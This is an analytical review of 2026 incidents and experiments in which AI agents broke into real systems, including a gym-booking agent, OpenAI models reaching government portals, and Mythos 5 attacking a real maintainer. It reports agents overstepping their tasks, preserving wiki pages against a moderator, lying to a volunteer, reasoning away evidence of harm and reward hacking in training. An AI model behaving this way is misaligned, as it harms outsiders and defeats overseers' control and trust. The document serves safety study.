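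Even so, a model's record depends heavily on the situations it has been tested in. Anthropic's July search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12, which is nearly 2,000 times as high. Much of that gap comes from differences in what was counted. Anthropic looked for successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts, and Anthropic's total includes many runs in which a model may never have come near a way out of the test. Neither figure measures how often Claude attacks outsiders in general.

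To measure how much worse Mythos 5 is than its rivals, AISI would need to give every model the same number of runs with the same working prompt, and remove whatever each agent leaves behind before the next one starts. It would also need to run the tests where the agents couldn't reach a real volunteer, which again raises the problem that an agent may act differently in a simulation.

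## Break-ins during ordinary tasks

The agents in the July incidents had been told to hack something, so one can argue that they merely attacked the wrong target. That argument doesn't apply to an agent asked to book a gym class or look up a statistic. If agents attack only because people tell them to, we should never see them break into anything during such tasks.

### The gym booking

Andrew Bird built his booking agent because he was tired of refreshing his gym's page. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird wrote that the agent handled the annoying part and then "kept going". The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, the same open-source program that the hackers in Taiwan used. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the episode to 30 April 2026.

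While trying to book classes, the agent found that the gym's software hardly checked what each customer was allowed to do. It told Bird that it could book him into classes weeks before they opened. According to Schneier, Bird then asked whether it was possible to move him from fourth place to the top of the waiting list for a class later that week.

The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. It told Bird that this was a test that had worked, and that he was now third. When Bird asked it to put the person back, it said it couldn't. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent explained why by describing the software's authorisation processes.

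Bird asked the agent to make bookings, and then asked what it could do about the waiting list. People often phrase requests as questions, so the agent could reasonably infer that he wanted a better place. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes his question as a request to move him up. He had also just learned that the agent could get round the booking window, and an agent might take his asking about the waiting list next as a sign that he didn't mind bending the gym's rules.

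But nothing Bird wrote implied that a stranger should lose their place. The agent chose that method and tried it on a real customer without asking Bird or checking whether it could reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate described the removal as something the user "didn't explicitly approve", which allows for the possibility that he had hinted at it.

In the agent's favour, it stopped after one cancellation, although getting Bird to the top would have taken three. It also told him straight away what it had done, unlike the agent that lied to a volunteer in AISI's test, so its behaviour looks reckless rather than deceitful.

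The case still has little documentation. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* notes that neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment. Bird called the episode a warning to use the agent responsibly, which puts part of the responsibility on him.

### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions like those users might ask, and expects them to answer from published statistics. In June 2026 it asked an experimental model about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was for internal use only and, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

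On 18 June, the model had trouble getting figures from a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model examined the site's source code and other technical information. The model got into a non-public part of the site, ran commands there, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own.

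The Australian government gives the same main facts. The site holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network.

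The two accounts differ on what first stopped the model. OpenAI wrote of difficulties in obtaining the information. Albanese said the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Live Science reports, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said it had "scaled the fence". The difference matters because, if the model's requests were denied, it chose to get around a limit rather than a technical fault such as a page failing to load. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* notes that the technical details were not public, so outsiders can't tell which it was.

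On either account, the model went well beyond its task. It was looking for real statistics on the real web, so it had much less reason than the agents in the hacking tests to think everything it could reach was part of an exercise.

OpenAI named three other Australian bodies whose websites its agents had used in June. The table follows its own description, as IT-Online relays it.

| Body | What the agents did | What they obtained |
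|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (the Medicare site) | Got into a non-public part and ran commands | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Queried a public crime map, using credentials that the map supplies to browsers | Configuration, logs and website metadata, but no individuals' crime records |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an access key that they found exposed | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics |
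| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved data through third-party browsing and download services, and separately tried and failed to bypass access controls | Aggregate statistics that were apparently public already |

Only the first case is clearly a break-in. The crime map sends its credentials to visitors' browsers, and a curious human researcher might have sent the same requests without thinking of it as hacking. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of the Victorian data should have been accessible. Counting four hacked agencies is therefore an overstatement, although the failed attempts at the health institute are still evidence of what the agents would try.

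OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. It discovered the intrusion after 54 days, on 11 August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It then waited another 30 days before emailing a public inbox that researchers use to report vulnerabilities. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The delay was a human failure, but it came after the intrusion and so can't explain it. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

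### More than a hundred notices

The Medicare site was one of many. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of organisations about its models' activity. A week later, Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 and was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data.

Not all of these incidents were break-ins. OpenAI's criteria, quoted in *What Also Happened* by thezvi, cover models that may have bypassed security controls, made a service less available, or harmed a website in some other way. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists the use of exposed passwords and "agent spam", OpenAI's term for material that agents post on other people's sites and that somebody has to clean up.

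Engadget's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that most of the activity the company had reviewed "involved routine research tasks". The spokesperson said government sites were involved because models often use them as authoritative sources. In one case, an agent found login details for a US Census Bureau website exposed online and used them to get data. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the agent should not have done this and said the data was not sensitive.

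Outside researchers found further attempts, using evidence that doesn't depend on what OpenAI chose to disclose. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined requests that agents had sent through two public web services, one of them a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude, failed attempt to get past its normal filters.

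The researchers inferred from the requests that the agents were probably trying to answer a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of web research. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", and 99.6 per cent of those matched the question. So the agents were apparently being scored on finding an obscure fact and had not been told to hack. OpenAI was still investigating whether the agents were its own.

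Cable and colleagues found similar failed attempts against Canada's national archives, made during a search for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. An earlier report from Transluce, the research lab where several of these researchers work, describes agents trying to get a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library. After ordinary requests failed, the agents sent seven that tested the site for weaknesses, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Transluce found no sign that any of the seven worked.

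### Thirteen thousand edits to a wiki

In another case, the agents used a site that anyone could edit, so they didn't have to break in. On 24 May, OpenAI's agents started leaving lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. According to Willison's timeline, activity rose sharply two weeks later, with about 13,000 edits in a week. The agents were using the wiki to store information and coordinate with each other.

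On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting their pages and started making longer-lasting backup copies. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July. OpenAI staff knew about the episode for weeks before it became public, and the company acknowledged it only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

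The harm was small compared with the Medicare intrusion, but the wiki case is in one respect better evidence about propensity. Bird's agent could have misread a hint, and the Medicare model may have only encountered a faulty page. The agents on the wiki could see that somebody was removing their work, and at least some of them responded by making it harder to remove.

An internal OpenAI model broke a more explicit limit. It was told to report some test results only in Slack, a workplace messaging service. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model instead followed the test's own public instructions and posted the results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, after spending about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access. The conflicting instructions partly excuse posting on GitHub, but not getting past the restrictions.

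Earlier models had failed to post the material and given up on that part of the task. Changing the model therefore changed the result, which would not happen if a model added nothing of its own. But the earlier models seem to have been just as willing to post publicly. The newer model was probably more skilled or more persistent, and either can turn a harmless inclination into a breach.

### The release that OpenAI called off

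OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled after finding in its own tests that the model had problems staying within the scope of a task and seeking authorisation before certain actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points or on how it described its work to users.

By holding the model back, OpenAI treated respect for limits as something that one model can have less of than another. If scope depended only on what users write and what access they give, the company would have had little reason to do this, because it could have released the model with better advice for customers. The decision doesn't reveal how large the problem was. Jain's explanation included no failure rate, and OpenAI made the decision days after AISI had published its incident report, when a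 cautious company might well have raised its standards.

### Weak sites, broad access and unreleased models

Many of the sites were poorly protected. The gym's software lacked a basic check, and somebody had left the Census login and the Victorian access key where an agent could find them. Better protection would have prevented much of the harm. However, agents also tried and failed to get past controls at the Australian health institute, the Department of Education and the New Mexico library, so weak security doesn't explain why they made the attempts.

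Others, including NDTV, blame the permissions that people give to agents. NDTV cites the security foundation OWASP, which calls this problem "excessive agency". This explanation fits OpenAI's cases fairly well. An agent that only needs published statistics may not need unrestricted internet access, and OpenAI conceded that in some cases it had not applied the ideal restrictions.

The argument fits Bird less well. He let the agent book classes for him, which the task required. Its power over other customers' reservations came from a flaw he had no reason to expect, and a user can't withhold access he doesn't know exists. Requiring approval before any change that affected somebody else would have helped, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

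The objection about research settings is stronger. The Medicare model was never meant for the public, and it lacked safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI's incidents are therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT would do with the same question about skin medicines. The objection doesn't apply to the gym case, because Bird was an ordinary user with a working assistant, but that is a single case. The gap between research and products may also be narrowing. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* notes that OpenAI launched its Dots agents for some paying subscribers on 29 September, as part of a shift towards AI that completes tasks with less supervision.

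### Incidents without a denominator

These cases show that agents sometimes break into systems when nobody has mentioned hacking, but they can't show how often, because the reports don't count the tasks that went well. Suppose 100 notices came from 100 different tasks. The rate would be one in 1,000 if OpenAI's agents had carried out 100,000 research tasks, and one in 100,000 if they had carried out 10 million (both totals are invented). The number of tasks behind the notices is also uncertain, since many agents can work on one question and a single agent can visit many sites.

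In the Canadian data, 13 of 899 requests (1.4 per cent) contained an attack. That percentage can mislead, because if one agent sent all 899 requests while working on one question, the attack rate per task was one out of one.

The known cases are also a biased sample, in both directions. There are probably more cases, because OpenAI hadn't finished its search and Cable and colleagues could see only the traffic that passed through two services. But an agent that books a gym class without breaking into anything doesn't make the news, which can make break-ins seem more common than they are.

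Anthropic's search covered a known number of transcripts, about 481 million, and its result suggests that serious break-ins by Claude are very rare. Anthropic also told the Australian inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with the country's government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). But a search for severe cases could easily miss minor ones, such as a cancelled gym reservation. AISI's figure of ten runs in 122 doesn't measure how often agents break in during ordinary tasks, because those agents were told to hack.

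A useful test would give a model many harmless tasks, block the honest route in some of them, and report separate break-in rates for the blocked and unblocked tasks. Most of the agents described here had met an obstacle first, such as a full class, a failed request or a site that turned away automated visitors. Suppose an agent met an obstacle in one task out of 100 and broke in on one out of 100 of those tasks (again, invented figures). Its overall rate would be one in 10,000, but the relevant rate for a customer who wants a place in a full class would be one in 100.

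## Experiments that re-ran the incidents with changed conditions

The record of an incident shows only what the agent did. To find out what it would have done if told that its victim was a real person, investigators can change the text the model received, let it continue from there a few dozen times and count how often it still attacks. This works because the model has no memory of the first run and responds only to the text it receives.

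In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran the worst case from AISI's tests under changed conditions. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a volunteer's software project. AISI's August report, which Willison quotes, had left it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Anthropic ran similar experiments on that case and on its own incidents.

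### How a re-run works

A long task produces more text than a model can process at once. Developers usually handle this with compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far, and the program deletes the earlier text and continues from the summary. Compaction is a convenient point for investigators to change what the agent knows.

Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the recorded run just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and produced a summary of the run so far. The original wording called the project's real maintainers "personas", so the researchers replaced such words in every version they tested. They then added up to 16 corrections. Some gave evidence, such as that one maintainer's account was much older than the exercise. Others stated outright that the agent was on the live public internet, that the maintainers were not authorised targets or that the attack would affect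 real people.

The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. It could request its usual tools, but none of them ran. A second model, which had no internet access, made up the results, following the original record where it could. The re-runs therefore couldn't harm anyone. Claude Opus 5 then judged whether the attack had continued. The researchers did 25 runs with each even number of corrections from zero to 16, or 225 runs per model.

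In separate runs, the researchers gave the model the same edited summary but, instead of letting it work, asked it a direct question, such as whether the attack would harm a real person. The question therefore could not influence the runs in which the model acted.

### Sixteen corrections and a prohibition

After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. But even with all 16 corrections in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate in this situation above about 89 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A run counted as "continued" if the model prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action.

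According to one of the corrections, nothing in the exercise used the victim's software, so the attack could not lead to the flag. This correction should have stopped even an agent whose only goal was the flag.

The researchers then added a section whose heading included "DO NOT ATTACK". In it, they repeated that the maintainers were real outsiders, prohibited any action that could influence them and told the agent to reverse what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs (12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 31 per cent).

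This result can be read as evidence that clear instructions work. A few lines of text cut the attacks from 25 in 25 to three in 25, and AISI had not given its agents any such instruction in the original test. The experiment also made it hard for the prohibition to work. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that limits on scope would often appear in the system's or user's instructions, not in the agent's own notes. The notes also still listed parts of the attack among the agent's next steps, so the agent had to work out whether the plan or the ban was current.

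The ban still failed in three of 25 runs, or about one in eight, which makes it a poor safeguard for strangers. The summary in those three runs stated that the maintainers were real and out of scope, and that the agent must not attack them. These failures fit the strongest claim about intrinsic danger, that a model does harm even when its instructions set reasonable limits, although 25 runs are too few to tell how often this happens.

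The ban worked much better than the facts, which is also worrying. Mythos 5 apparently needed an explicit order to leave strangers alone, at least once it was this far into the task. People can only prohibit what they foresee, so a model that responds to orders but not to facts is least reliable in situations nobody planned for.

### The gap between answers and actions

Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models. Six of them, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently continued the attack under conditions in which they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack.

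The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and little or none in the others. Anthropic also found that the phrasing of a question affected the answers in its own incidents, so "six of seven" is the result for one wording.

When a model continued the attack, its written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In many runs, then, the model may not have considered that it was hurting someone. A direct question makes a model consider harm, but a long task full of technical problems may not. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed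 to test this.

Asking an agent whether it might be causing real harm doesn't reliably stop it. Anthropic took the record of the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, paused it at many points, and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. When the model admitted some possibility of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and asserted that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was continuing, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most.

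The gap between what the model said and what it did is a serious problem for anyone who assesses a model by interviewing it, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* had warned. A developer who showed Mythos 5 the corrected summary and asked about the attack would have got a reassuring answer, even though the model went on to attack every time.

### A hundred invented exercises

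Re-running an incident tests only one situation, so Järviniemi and colleagues also used 100 different hacking exercises in simulated environments. AISI had already used this evaluation in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Each exercise specified a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers counted how often a model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

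| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Three Claude models newer than Mythos 5 did so in 1 per cent of runs or fewer.

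The reasons in the last column affect how some of the rates should be read. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so its zero may reflect a lack of skill more than restraint. GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse, but when it held back, it usually reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. Mythos 5 mostly cited obstacles, which suggests that it would have attacked in more than 60 per cent of runs if attacking had been easier. These reasons are only indicative, because many transcripts contained a mixture.

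The rates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra need further caution. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often with a higher limit. GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, and the model may behave differently when it treats them as real.

Mythos 5's 60 per cent is well above the 21 per cent of runs in which it went out of scope during AISI's original test. The invented exercises all start after a series of failures, when an agent has most reason to look for another way in, so the evaluation does not measure how often Mythos 5 would attack an outsider in ordinary hacking tests, let alone in ordinary work. It does show that the incident was not a freak event and that models differ greatly on the same exercises.

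When models did attack, they generally treated the outsider as an intended part of the task. Some treated a routine instruction to continue as permission.

### Before and after an attack begins

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, the same day as AISI's study, and covers the same attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the record. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent of replays under similar conditions.

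This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model adds nothing of its own. But the comparison has a weakness, because the other models had to continue work that Mythos 5 had started. Anthropic warned in September that such replays do not reliably show what a model would do if it had started the task itself.

Anthropic also kept the model the same and changed the information it had. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the researchers edited Mythos 5's internal notes before the attack to include a warning that its actions could harm real people. This cut the rate at which it began the attack from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

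The table also includes results from Anthropic's September re-runs of its own incidents. In one incident, Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's.

| Incident and model | What the researchers added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 | Warning of harm before the attack | Attacks began in 13% of replays instead of 83% |
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 | Evidence of real developers during the attack | Model stopped in 5% of replays instead of 2% |
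| Malicious package, Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the systems were real | No significant change in behaviour |
| Malicious package, Mythos 5 | One line stating that the host was on the public internet | No uploads by the original route |
| Similar company name, Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the business was years old | Acted against the company in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Similar company name, Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
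| Similar company name, Opus 4.7 | Instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

Timing seems to explain much of the pattern for Mythos 5. Infobae reports that Anthropic calls the effect "momentum", meaning that after several steps of a plan, the model came to believe the plan was sound because of its own progress notes. Anthropic had measured something similar in September by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped 55 per cent of the time if one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and 40 per cent if three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder.

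AISI's 16 corrections fit this pattern. The researchers restarted the run after the agent had posted a bug report meant to trick the maintainer, so their experiment is comparable to the replays Anthropic started after the attack had begun, in which evidence about the victims made hardly any difference. Anthropic's result suggests that an early warning prevents most of the attacks, so AISI's result alone does not show that Mythos 5 always ignores warnings of harm.

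The effect of the single line about the public internet seems to conflict with AISI's result, since AISI's summary contained a similar statement and the attack continued. This is possibly because Anthropic put its line into the latest tool output, before the agent had carried out its plan, while AISI's statement was one detail in a long account of an attack already in progress. Even with Anthropic's line, the model didn't give up the idea completely, and in 22 per cent of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

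Changes to permission affected Opus 4.7 more than changes to timing. It had already recognised that the company was real, so further evidence of this added no new information. Its reasoning questioned its right to attack in only 1.5 per cent of re-runs. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75 per cent of samples. But when the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one.

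Poor instructions explain much of Opus 4.7's behaviour, because a plain statement about access stopped the attack. They explain less of Mythos 5's behaviour, because in AISI's experiment it attacked despite being told that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and sometimes despite an outright ban. The incidents were different, so this is not a clean comparison of the models, but it shows why the claim that better instructions would have prevented an attack can be right about one agent and only partly right about another.

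Anthropic's internal research model had attacked outside systems after its target shut down. In one re-run, the investigators told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It then abandoned the task every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. People who set up such tests could easily add this option, whatever they think about the model's character.

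The same model's decision to stop when it recognised a real company was unusual. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. But if a run that fails to stop early is also unlikely to stop later, the attack could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

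### Anthropic's changed verdict

In its first explanation, on 30 July, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to operational failures" because Claude's reasoning regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation.

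By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and what it later called recklessness. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic classed both problems as misalignment and renamed motivated reasoning "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing.

Anthropic judged the same events in September as in July, apart from the fourth incident, which its main experiments did not cover, but it treated the models' written reasoning differently. In July, it had taken this reasoning largely at face value, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

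Anthropic did not withdraw its July explanation, which blamed the operational set-up. In September it concluded that the model had also failed. Critics who blame the set-up therefore can't cite the July explanation as the company's real view, nor can those who blame the model claim that Anthropic has cleared the set-up.

The two organisations also had different reasons to be biased. AISI had run a test with open internet access and no filters, so it would benefit if the model were blamed, while Anthropic had built the model and would benefit if the test were blamed. Their similar conclusions about Mythos 5 are therefore somewhat reassuring, but the two studies are not fully independent because the organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings. METR is also due to review the AISI incident.

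### Did the models think it was all a simulation?

Anthropic's view in July was that a model is doing its job when it attacks what it believes is a fake company in a hacking exercise. This is still the main objection to calling the behaviour misaligned.

Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In 76 per cent of those harmful runs, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the systems were real but reasoned that the people were bots or actors. It did not state in any harmful run that both the systems and the people were real.

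To test whether the model had good grounds for what it wrote, Anthropic showed each tool result from the malicious-package incident by itself to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as signs of a real system for only 1 per cent of its actions. It had treated the results as part of a simulation for 72 per cent and ignored the question for the other 27 per cent. The model was therefore able to recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while it was working.

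Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often these appeared in answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, and it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. In 12 per cent, it cited dates in 2026 as a sign of fakery, although the year was 2026.

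Another argument, in 17 per cent of the answers, was that no proper exercise would authorise an attack on a stranger, so the organisers must have planted the maintainer. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. It also treats the best reason not to attack, that no proper exercise would authorise it, as evidence that attacking is fine.

All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. By itself this is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because the maintainer was real, and a model arguing for a simulation was bound to need worse arguments than one arguing against it. The comparison between models is more persuasive, because Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

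Mythos 5's answers also got worse as the attack went on. In the runs with all 16 corrections, it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers had Opus 5 assess whether the new tool results justified this change. Opus 5 judged that the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, were neutral in six and supported a link in one.

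AISI's term "motivated reasoning" suggests that the model was looking for an excuse to finish its task, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that its reasoning was biased. Mythos 5 started from a correct belief, since the original exercise was simulated, and may have extended that belief to everything it met. Compaction, which replaces the record with a summary, also affected its answers. During the malicious-package incident, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88 per cent of answers soon after choosing its plan, and in almost none by the time it published the package. After a later compaction, the figure rose to about 40 per cent. This pattern seems to reflect the influence of accumulated text as much as the pursuit of a goal.

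Other results suggest that the model's answers were not entirely candid. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the investigators described the question as private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output described something real in 19 per cent of the actions for which Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated. These descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats them as weak evidence.

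The objection is harder to reconcile with what happened when researchers weakened Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation. When the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, signs that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs either way. If believing in a simulation had made the attack acceptable, so much more doubt should have made attacks rarer. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was real stopped them. A careful human tester with the same doubts would hold off until certain that the target was fake.

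The agent's reasoning in the original AISI record is similarly mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent as saying it seemed more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it then treated developers it found there as part of the exercise.

Re-runs can't fully settle the matter because they are simulations. A model that calls its surroundings fake during a re-run is right, even if its reasons are bad, and it may be more willing to attack as a result. This problem seems minor for Mythos 5, which considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9 per cent of AISI's re-runs. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because the problem was so large for that model. A model may also suspect a simulation without writing it down.

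Suspicion can also distort the results in the other direction, because a model that realises somebody is testing its conduct may behave better than it otherwise would. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of runs, although it identified the exercise's purpose 45 per cent of the time when researchers asked.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. They cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic, which was ordinary use, contained signs that the model thought it was in a simulation. Since models evidently make this mistake outside tests, testers can't safely dismiss a result because the model thought it was in a simulation. But the recommendation can go too far when a model has good evidence that the scenario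 is fake. Testers learn little from an attack in that case about how the model would treat a real person, and a score that counts it the same as an attack made without such evidence will overstate the danger.

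## Training records, newer models and safeguards

Mythos 5 attacked far more readily than other models in the same re-runs, which suggests that developers' choices matter. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their training records for the source of their models' behaviour.

### What OpenAI's training rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions from millions of past training and test runs. It found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the Hugging Face attack. In one run that contributed to the main research model, agents also became more likely to probe systems outside their task, especially when a tool or connection they expected was missing or broken.

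In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library (a collection of ready-made code) without seeing the original. It was allowed to send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and submitted the copy. This earned a reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a model attempts a task 1,000 times, copying the answer in 10 attempts and working honestly in 990. All 10 copies pass, but only one in ten honest attempts does, which makes 99. If the developer trains the model to imitate its successful attempts, 10 of the 109 examples (9 per cent) will be copies. In each round,

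new odds of copying = old odds × (success rate of copying ÷ success rate of honest work).

Here the odds of copying grow tenfold each round, so the share of attempts that copy rises from 1 per cent to 9, then 50, then 91. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the scorer checks only whether the answer is correct.

Real training changes a model more gradually and uses many tasks at once, so one flawed task would not dominate like this. But the formula shows why impossible tasks are so harmful in training. Honest work never succeeds on them, so any reward goes to an agent that found another way. OpenAI describes an agent that had to set a particular time for a post on a test website, but the site had no option for this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks, but that the scale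 of its training makes it difficult to ensure every problem can be solved as intended.

These records show that OpenAI rewarded some of the behaviour, but not that the rewards caused the attack in July. The model might have learned only to copy libraries, or more generally to look for a way round any obstacle. In an experiment relevant to this question, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did. The researchers had made the break-in easy, so the difference reflects willingness to attack more than skill.

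This is the most direct evidence that training can create the tendency. However, Anthropic was trying to produce a model that cheated, and a few faulty tasks in an otherwise normal training run may have a much weaker effect.

### Persistence and cooperation

OpenAI wants its models to be persistent, because difficult tasks take a long time. Its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and those allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the message board.

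This does not necessarily mean that longer reasoning makes a model worse. If each agent had a constant 1 per cent chance per hour of turning to the board (an invented figure), about 10 per cent of agents would have done so after 10 hours and 39 per cent after 50. Long runs may also change how a model behaves, as the "momentum" in Anthropic's replays suggests. Either way, a developer could reduce the risk by stopping agents sooner, but the agents would then fail at some of the tasks that make them useful. The danger is probably hard to remove, since customers value the same persistence that gives an agent time to find a way past a limit.

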